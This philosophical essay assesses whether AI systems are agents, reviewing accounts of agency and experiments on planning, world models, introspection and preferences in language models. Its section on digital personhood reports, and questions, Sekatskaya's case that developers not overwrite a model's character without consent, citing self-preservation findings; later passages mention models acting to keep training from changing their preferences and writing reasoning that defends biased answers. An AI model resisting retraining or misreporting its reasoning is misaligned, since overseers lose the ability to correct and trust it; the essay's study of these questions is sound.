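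*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) adapts the definition from *Discovering Agents*. In this version, an agent must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. Each ability comes in levels. The levels for representing outcomes follow Pearl's ladder, from association through intervention to counterfactuals. Adaptation can be contextual (responding to the present situation), parametric (changing the settings that link situations to actions) or reflective (rethinking how one learns or decides).

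Miehling and colleagues place humans at the top of their scale of agency, with counterfactual models and reflective adaptation. A self-driving car models interventions and adapts to context. A language model also adapts to context but models only associations. They exclude a thermostat because it has no outcome model and doesn't adapt. On this scale, counterfactual modelling marks a high degree of agency, but a system can be an agent without it. Reflective adaptation doesn't require full preference revision. One of their examples is a person who switches from trial and error to following a rule, which someone can do without changing what they ultimately want. No level on the scale requires a lasting model of oneself.

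Miehling and colleagues' low rating of language models, from February 2025, applies to a model on its own. They also argue that a system of models, tools and people can have abilities that none of its parts has. For example, a coding assistant that changes one line and reruns the test learns what the change does, even if its network started with only correlations. So their rating does not settle how language-model agents should score, especially later ones.

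A profile of a system's capacities is more informative than a yes or no, but it doesn't settle how much of each capacity is enough to count as an agent. Symons and Abumusab argued in 2024 that studying agency in dimensions and degrees is more useful than looking for a threshold. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil reply that we need a threshold because people treat agents differently from other things. We rely on machines, they say, but we don't trust them as we trust people. If we took a language model to be an agent like us, we might give it responsibilities and leave it to carry them out.

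People often have to make yes-or-no decisions about AI systems, but different decisions may need different thresholds. A company deciding whether an AI system that buys timber may sign contracts unsupervised needs to know how reliably the system plans and how much damage it could do. Someone deciding whether to blame the system for a bad contract needs to know whether it can assess its reasons. A single profile of the system's capacities could inform both decisions without implying that the system passes or fails in general.

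### Three systems compared

The table applies the main criteria to three systems: a chess engine that searches possible moves and doesn't learn between games, a model-free reinforcement-learning agent that is still learning to play a video game, and a language-model coding assistant that has tools and keeps notes between jobs.

| Criterion | Chess engine | Game-playing learner | Coding assistant |
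|---|---|---|---|
| Maintains itself by what it does | No | No | No |
| Has an individual history that shapes its actions | No | Yes | Yes, in its notes |
| Can add to its repertoire | No | Only within fixed controls | Yes, by writing scripts |
| Is clearly best explained as making choices | No, according to List | Unclear | Plausibly |
| Pursues a goal in a minimal sense | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Starts acting without a prompt | No | Yes | No, but it continues through a task |
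| Affects the world beyond a game | No | No | Yes |
| Predicts the results of its options | Yes | No | Sometimes, as when it writes out a plan |
| Adapts when its actions have new effects | No | Yes, by further learning | Yes, by using new information |
| Chooses its own final goals | No | No | Mostly no |

Dung rates chess engines and game-playing learners on some of these criteria, but most of the entries apply an account to a system its authors did not assess. The entries for the coding assistant describe a design that includes notes and tools. Without these, several of those entries would change to "no".

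Modelling alternatives is a poor guide to how much agency a machine has in other respects. The chess engine compares alternative futures far more thoroughly than a person does but meets few of the other criteria, while the learner compares none but acts without prompts and adapts when the game changes. All three systems seem to have minimal agency in Sebo's sense, which doesn't require self-maintenance, although the chess engine's environment is very limited. Whether the assistant also has intentional agency depends partly on whether its internal states represent its situation and aims, which List's condition of control also requires.

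### Does it matter who set the goal?

None of the three systems chose its final goal. Barandiaran and Almendros treat this as part of the evidence that a language model is not an agent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil argue that every agent starts this way, because its first goals come from a designer or, metaphorically, from nature. Miehling and colleagues avoid the dispute by requiring only autonomy in means, so a system can count as an agent if it works out for itself how to reach a goal that someone else gave it.

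Sebo warns against holding machines to a stricter standard than humans. List points out that if free will required control over everything that had shaped a person's character, nobody could have it. The same is true of agency. Suppose an engineer built a robot salmon that swam upstream as persistently as a real one and found its way around the same obstacles. The real salmon's goal comes from natural selection and the robot's from the engineer, but neither chose its goal. If the real salmon is acting, we need some reason other than the source of the robot's goal to deny that the robot is acting too.

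The enactive account offers another reason to treat a salmon and the robot differently, because the salmon's body produces and repairs itself and the robot's doesn't. The account applies the same test to bacteria, people and machines, so it isn't a double standard, and Sebo's warning isn't a reason to reject it. Someone could still reject the test as too biological.

The argument from training is weaker, because a system need not pursue the objective that shaped it. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet someone who walks to a barber's shop is going for a haircut. Sekatskaya (2026) makes a similar point about thought in *Against Coercion*, saying that critics confuse the objective of predicting text with the mechanism that achieves it. A model trained to predict text might develop other goals or have no stable goals at all. We can't tell which from the training objective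 alone.

Critics might be more concerned about who controls the goal. The user can tell the coding assistant to stop repairing a program and write a poem, and it will usually switch. A human assistant in Gus's shop also sweeps the floor because Gus tells her to, but she has her own reasons for doing so and can leave if he asks too much. Chai and Railton observe that humans and other natural agents change their final goals as well as their plans. This is a real difference between the two assistants, but it mainly concerns rational agency. While repairing the program, the coding assistant can still choose its steps in light of its goal.

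AI systems also don't always accept the goals they receive. Many language models, for instance, refuse some harmful requests. Developers trained them to do this, but Larry's parents also taught him to refuse certain things. It matters more whether a system could come to question the standards by which it refuses.

Another objection is that systems that wait for a prompt don't act on their own. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that we should see what they do as a collaboration in which humans initiate and supervise the machine's agency. List replies that a system could be an agent while a task lasts and dormant otherwise, like an animal in hibernation. His reply is persuasive, since a firefighter who waits all night for an alarm is still acting when she drives to the fire. Waiting for a prompt limits when a system acts, and the person who gave the prompt may share responsibility for the result.

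### Digital agenthood and personhood

Sekatskaya goes further than most of these authors and argues that some AI systems may come to deserve legal recognition as agents. She is a functionalist, so she identifies mental states by their causal roles and not by the material that realises them. She calls current reasoning models "emergent agents" if they show self-preservation and respond to reasons in a weak sense. (Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in text before answering.) Her evidence for self-preservation comes mainly from experiments on Anthropic's Claude models.

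For Sekatskaya, a genuine digital agent would also need continuity over time and a stable "personality frame", a core of reasoning abilities, preferences and higher-order goals that guides what it does. It could change itself profoundly, as long as the changes grew out of this core. These conditions are close to a lasting self-model and preference revision, but she requires them for free and responsible agency. She allows that agency in general comes in degrees and places current language models somewhere in the middle.

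She adds two conditions an AI must meet to hold moral values as people do. Under the Natural Agenthood Condition, the system must be able to start actions, respond to reasons and develop its own character by adjusting its weights (the numbers that make up its network) as it gains experience. Its developers must not overwrite that character without its consent. Under the Legal Agenthood Condition, others must accept it as an agent and give it corresponding rights, including protection from interference it has not agreed to.

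Continuity and a stable character are plausible requirements for holding a system responsible for what it did last year. The ban on overwriting is harder to apply. Developers create the system's character by training it, so Sekatskaya needs to explain when training stops forming a character and starts overwriting one. Parents face a similar question, but a child has some character before they start to teach it. The emphasis on weights also seems too narrow. If a language-model agent developed stable preferences through its notes, erasing the notes could change it as much as retraining would.

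Sekatskaya's argument for legal rights depends on these richer abilities, not on agency alone. A rat pursues goals, but few people conclude that the law should treat it as a person. Many countries already treat companies as legal persons for some purposes, without deciding whether companies have minds. Sekatskaya is right that a company's ownership of an AI system doesn't show that the system isn't a person, since slave-owners also claimed people as property. But that only removes one argument against AI personhood. An argument for it would have to show that a system meets conditions like hers, and a coding assistant could choose its own steps towards a goal without meeting them.

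## What do experiments show about the three capacities in language models?

A coding assistant can choose its own steps towards a goal, but this doesn't show that it compares alternatives, knows anything about itself or can assess what it wants. It will usually give a sensible answer if asked, but language models learn from text by people who weigh options, describe themselves and argue about what matters, so a model could write "I considered two plans" whether or not it considered anything.

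The imitation objection shows that fluent text is poor evidence that models have the three capacities. It doesn't show that models lack them, since imitating a planner in situations nobody has written about might require planning. Better evidence comes from experiments that a model couldn't pass by repeating what people write, either because researchers change something inside the network or because the situation has no close precedent in text.

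### Planning a rhyme

A language model produces one token at a time. When it writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, it could look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end, or it could choose an ending first and write a line that leads to it.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to find out whether it plans its rhymes in advance. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes how they gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it can follow with a line ending in "rabbit". They used a tool that separates the network's activity into "features", patterns that each tend to stand for one recognisable thing, such as a word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had started writing the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green",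 the ending changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time.

A plan should affect the steps towards a goal as well as the final step. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report in *What's the plan?* that the words before the rhyme changed too. Claude originally wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", but with "rabbit" suppressed it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This is good evidence of planning in those poems. However, it comes from a few examples in one privately owned model, and the Anthropic researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

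In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for planning in the openly available Qwen-3 models. They distinguish forward planning, in which an early representation causes a later word, from backward planning, in which it also shapes the words in between. Their simplest test requires planning only one word ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" correctly, a model must write "an" before "accountant". Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns) always wrote "a". The model with 14 billion wrote "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. Switching off its features for the coming word reduced its accuracy on these cases, and strengthening such features corrected many of the models' mistakes.

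Couplets gave weaker results. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the features for a new rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models used that rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words before it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had. The models seemed to write most of the line without regard to the rhyme, then retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line as they neared the end.

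Maar and colleagues are much more positive. They tested 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and concluded that implicit planning is universal in such models. When they changed the internal state at a single token near the end of the first line, both the rhyme and the words before it changed. They also removed the last word from second lines that the models had written, then asked each model to fill it in without seeing the first line. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. But a shared subject could explain part of this result. A first line that ends in "night" makes a second line about stars or darkness more likely, and a line about stars may well end in "light" without any plan.

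Where researchers intervene also matters. Changing a model's state at the last word of the first line is much like changing the word itself, so even an improvising model would follow the new rhyme. The line break is a better place to look for a plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the state at the line break. When they replaced that state with one from a poem that had a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B adopted the new rhyme, up to 63 per cent of the time. The others still relied on the last word of the first line. So a model can contain information about a future word at a certain point without using it from there, like the robot with the lookup table.

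The 63 per cent figure is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of prompts. Jacopin found no sign of a plan at the line break in four models with fewer than three billion parameters. Replacing the whole state there produced the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin takes this to limit how far the Anthropic result extends, but not to refute it.

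Some language models prepare for a word before they write it, but most of the open models tested probably don't plan a whole line. The largest of these open models dates from 2024, so later models may plan more. Preparing for one ending does not amount to modelling alternatives. The Claude experiment comes closest to showing that a model does the latter, because features for two possible endings were active at once, but it does not show that the model predicted what each ending would lead to and compared the results.

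A model can also write out several plans and compare them, but what it writes may not reflect how it chose. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that defended it. An experimenter could test whether a written comparison influences the choice by editing it halfway through, for example by swapping the predicted costs of two plans, and seeing whether the choice changes.

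### Does accurate prediction produce a world model?

To compare plans well, an agent needs some idea of how the world works. Language models learn mainly by predicting text, and this might also teach them a model of the world the text describes. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether accurate prediction brings this kind of understanding. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, only on simulated planets orbiting suns. It learned to predict the planets' positions in new solar systems almost perfectly.

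They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. The formulas the researchers found to summarise the network's answers made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to the next. In the formula for one sample, the force did not depend on distance.

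Force may be an unfair test, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun. The orbits therefore give a learner little information about that mass, which is part of Newton's formula. But Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness in simpler settings. In one, a person moves along a line of five squares, starting at the left end. "Right" and "right, right, left" both take her to the second square. The researchers gave each square an arbitrary label, taught the network from a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different routes to the same square. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model, the transformer scored 0.48, even though the moves it predicted were always legal.

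Networks trained on the board game Othello chose legal moves about 90 per cent of the time. When one of them had to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right. It had learned as much about the board as its task required, as we would expect if a system needs to make only the distinctions that matter to its goals.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the design of the planet experiment was partly responsible for the failure. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, and the network had to learn for itself that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training, the network learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also restricted how far back it could look, it came to represent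 forces, as Newton had. An approximation for one coordinate *x* shows why a short view can be enough:

*x*ₜ₊₁ ≈ 2*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁ + *a*(Δ*t*)²

The first two terms continue the present motion for another step of length Δ*t*, and *a* is the acceleration caused by gravity. A network given only the last two positions has to compute something like *a*, but one given a long stretch of the orbit can extend the curve instead. Prediction can therefore lead to a deeper model, although here the researchers already knew which model they wanted and chose the changes to produce it.

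These networks never acted on anything. *From Word to World* (2025) comes closer to an agent's situation by training language models to predict how simulated environments, described in text, would change after each action. With enough suitable training, the models kept track of an environment over many steps, and agents that used their predictions made safer decisions and learned more efficiently. The benefits depended on the environment's complexity and on how well the training covered the relevant behaviour. So language models can acquire world models in the sense that matters for agency, at least when trained to predict the effects of actions.

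### Using a model to ask "what if?"

An agent may have a world model and fail to use it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gave language-model agents a simulator to consult before acting. Many seldom used it, even when it would have helped, and larger or more capable models used it even less. Agents that did use it often simulated a single future and treated it as certain, or did not check where another choice would have led. Leahy and Carey suspect that young children make a similar mistake with the forked tube. The agents' behaviour may reflect overconfidence rather than inability, since they could have run the simulator twice.

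*World Agent* (2026) had eight models run a simulated world. The models had to turn the events of a story into correct changes to that world and carry the consequences forward. Their scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world, and every model was weakest at checking causal relations.

*Better Think Thrice* (2026) attributes poor counterfactual reasoning to training data that record only what happened, since nobody can observe what would have happened instead. This oversimplifies human text, which contains plenty of "what if?" reasoning by historians, novelists and people with regrets. But the imitation objection applies to that text too, because a model could answer a familiar counterfactual question by repeating what historians say.

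One way to meet the objection is to invent a world with unfamiliar rules. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a world in which force equals mass times velocity, so an object reaches full speed as soon as something pushes it and stops when the push ends. A model receives 12 plain observations and has to work out the rules without using words such as "velocity" or "mass". It fails if it writes that a push gradually builds up speed, because that is how ordinary physics works. The design is sensible, but the rules are not entirely new. Aristotle also thought that an object needs a continuing push to keep moving, and a model will have read about his physics.

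The test also concerns general rules, so it doesn't reach the third rung of Pearl's ladder. The two feeding machines could test that rung, because they differ only in whether the chain would have worked when the lever failed. An experimenter could describe each machine with invented objects in place of the lever and chain, and see whether the model answers differently for the two machines, as it should.

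### Knowing one's own dispositions

A self-model can be as simple as a representation of how one tends to behave. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and his colleagues trained language models on examples of a behaviour without describing it to them. Some models learned to prefer risky options, and others to write insecure code. When the researchers asked the models about themselves, those in the first group tended to describe themselves as risk-seeking, and one in the second group described its code as insecure.

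Copying from text cannot fully explain the models' descriptions of themselves, because no text said how these particular models would behave after their training. But the models may not have examined their own behaviour either. Training a model to take risks might make it act like a bold character, and bold characters in human writing describe themselves as bold. The training would then have produced both the behaviour and the description, without the model inferring one from the other.

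An experimenter could separate these explanations by training a model to have a fault that people who have it usually deny, such as overconfidence. If the model then described itself as overconfident, it would not be imitating how overconfident people usually describe themselves.

Betley's models may represent their dispositions without any memory of how they had behaved, as K.C. knew his new personality without remembering his past behaviour. But K.C. also knew that he had a past, and nothing in this experiment suggests that the models represented themselves as having one.

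### Detecting a planted concept

In 2025, Lindsey tested whether models could detect a much more temporary state. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes his method, called concept injection. He added a pattern that stands for a concept to a model's internal activity, then asked whether the model detected an "injected thought" and, if so, what it was about. This is a good way to address the imitation objection, because the model couldn't have learned from its training text which concept the experimenter would choose. The most successful models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept in only about a fifth of trials under the best conditions.

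The model has to name the right concept and also report that something is unusual before it has written anything that would reveal the concept. Naming the concept alone is not enough, because if adding the pattern for "bread" makes a model inclined to write about bread, it may answer "bread" to any question.

A model's "yes" can also be misleading. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injection made small open models more likely to say yes to questions whose answer is obviously no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. These models had apparently become more inclined to agree and were not detecting anything. The paper acknowledges that much larger models, such as Claude Opus 4, may not have this problem.

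*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) scored detection separately from identification in more than 87,000 injection trials on a Qwen model and a Llama model. It concludes that the ability to detect an injection does not depend on what is injected. If so, a model could notice that something was wrong without knowing what. That would still be a kind of self-model, since it represents one of the system's own states, but it would contain very little information.

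According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2026) used a small amount of extra training to raise models' detection rate to as much as 95.5 per cent, with no false alarms. The trained models also correctly identified 71.2 per cent of concepts that had not appeared in the training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* takes such results as a sign that ordinary tests underestimate what models can already do, but the extra training may instead have created the ability.

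*Latent Introspection* (2026) comes closest to testing memory. It reports that models can detect a concept injected into an earlier part of a conversation, even though the injection is switched off before they answer. The experiments mainly used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. But a model uses stored results from its earlier processing to produce each new token, so a trace of the injection was probably still available. The model could report that trace without representing itself as the one that had the thought.

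### What external memory adds

None of these experiments tests for a temporal self-model. A network could know that it takes risks, and detect that something has disturbed its activity, without representing itself as having existed yesterday. Software that stores notes gives a language-model agent facts about the past. K.C.'s case shows that facts can be enough for a temporal self-model, but the notes contribute to one only if the agent takes them to be about itself.

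An experimenter could test whether an agent distinguishes its own past from another's by using two agents that run on the same network but keep separate notes. Suppose each has broken a promise to a different customer. The experimenter gives the first agent both sets of notes, without names but with enough detail for it to work out which promise it made. If it apologises only for breaking its own promise, it is making the distinction. If it apologises for every promise that begins with "I", it is probably following a pattern it learned from human apologies.

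The experimenter could also insert a false entry into the notes. If Larry read in his diary that he had robbed a bank, he wouldn't just believe it, because it conflicts with too much of what he knows about himself. If an agent accepts any entry, it has a record of a past but hardly a model of its own past. Suppose instead that it rejects an entry because it could not have edited a file before it had access to that file. It is then using knowledge of itself at an earlier time, which would be good evidence of a temporal self-model, whether the information came from the network or from the notes.

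Even without such a model, notes can help a coding assistant finish a repair it began last week, just as Larry's calendar helps him get to Gus.

### Do a model's choices amount to preferences?

Researchers often study a language model's preferences by offering it pairs of outcomes and looking for a set of utilities, one for each outcome, that accounts for its choices. Mantas Mazeika and his colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025) by asking models which of two described outcomes they preferred. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) summarises their finding that more capable models have stronger and more coherent preferences. The later paper found the same pattern in the preferences that models revealed when choosing between real-world tasks.

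Utilities are easy to find, however, even where there is no stable preference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that must answer with a single token already follows a standard economic formula for choice. It gives each option a score *u*, and chooses option A over option B with probability

P(A) = e<sup>*u*(A)</sup> / (e<sup>*u*(A)</sup> + e<sup>*u*(B)</sup>)

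The scores may depend on something irrelevant. Suppose a model gives timber a score of 2 and cash a score of 1, but adds 1.5 to whichever option is labelled "A".

| Option with the label "A" | Score for timber | Score for cash | Chance of choosing timber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timber | 3.5 | 1 | 92% |
| Cash | 2 | 2.5 | 38% |

The model's choices fit the formula each time, but swapping the labels reverses its usual choice. A test of preferences should therefore check that choices stay the same when only the labels, order or wording change. The paper reports that the models had good coherence about economic matters but were clearly worse at ignoring economically irrelevant features.

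Results from other studies differ on how coherent models' preferences are. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. These utilities predicted those models' other choices with 94 per cent accuracy on average. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) used a more demanding test with options that differed by degree. For example, a model that prefers $1,000 to a week's holiday should also prefer $2,000 to it. Across nine versions of various models, choices showed an overall trend in 77 per cent of the sets of comparisons. On a stricter measure, which requires preferences to keep moving in the right direction, the average was only about 60 per cent, and some versions scored far lower.

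These results can both be right. Many pairs have a clear favourite, so a single ranking can predict most choices and still fail where the options are close. People are also inconsistent about close options, and we still think they have desires, so it would be unreasonable to require perfect coherence for intentional agency.

It is a more serious problem if a model's stated preferences don't affect what it does. A rat's desire for sucrose makes it press a lever, but *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* concludes that the preferences it measured did not affect models' behaviour in this way. *AI Revealed Preferences* also cites research in which different models stated almost identical values, agreeing far more than people do, but often did not behave as those values suggested. The close agreement probably reflects similar training, which doesn't make the values any less real. But if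 the values don't guide behaviour, we have little reason to treat them as more than learned answers to questionnaires.

A version of the devaluation test could help to separate the two. Suppose a coding assistant says it prefers short programs, and it regularly uses a tool that shortens them. An experimenter changes the tool so that it lengthens programs, and lets the assistant discover this while working on something else. If the assistant then stops using the tool without anyone mentioning length, its preference is affecting its actions and not just its answers. The experimenter would also have to make sure that the assistant's instructions didn't ask for short programs.

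### Changing a preference for a reason

Researchers have studied whether models have stable preferences more than whether models can assess and revise them. In some experiments, language models have acted to keep training from changing their preferences. A system that judges the future by its present preferences would do the same without assessing whether those preferences are worth having. Fictional machines also behave this way, so imitation is again a possible explanation.

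Language models sometimes change an answer merely because a user objects, so a test of preference revision would have to distinguish responding to a reason from giving in to pressure. Suppose a model consistently favours preserving old buildings over planting woodland. An experimenter could give some copies a good argument against this preference and others a bad argument of equal length and confidence. If both arguments changed the preference equally often, the model would be giving in to pressure. If only the good argument changed it, the model would be showing some sensitivity to reasons.

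The change should also extend to choices that the argument didn't mention, and it should last after the argument is gone from the model's context. Running a network doesn't change its weights, so a lasting revision would require further training or memory. An agent could record the new priority and the reason for it in its notes. The experimenter could then tell it that the argument had relied on a false claim. An agent that had changed its preference because of the argument should reconsider, while one that was only following its notes would carry on as before.

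It would still be hard to tell whether the agent had revised a final preference. If it favoured old buildings only because it thought people wanted them, learning that people prefer woodland would change how it tried to please people, but not its aim of pleasing them. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to use an argument that gives no new information about what people want, and check that the agent's other aims don't already explain its response. The same problem arises with people, such as the law student who discovers that he only ever wanted to please his father.
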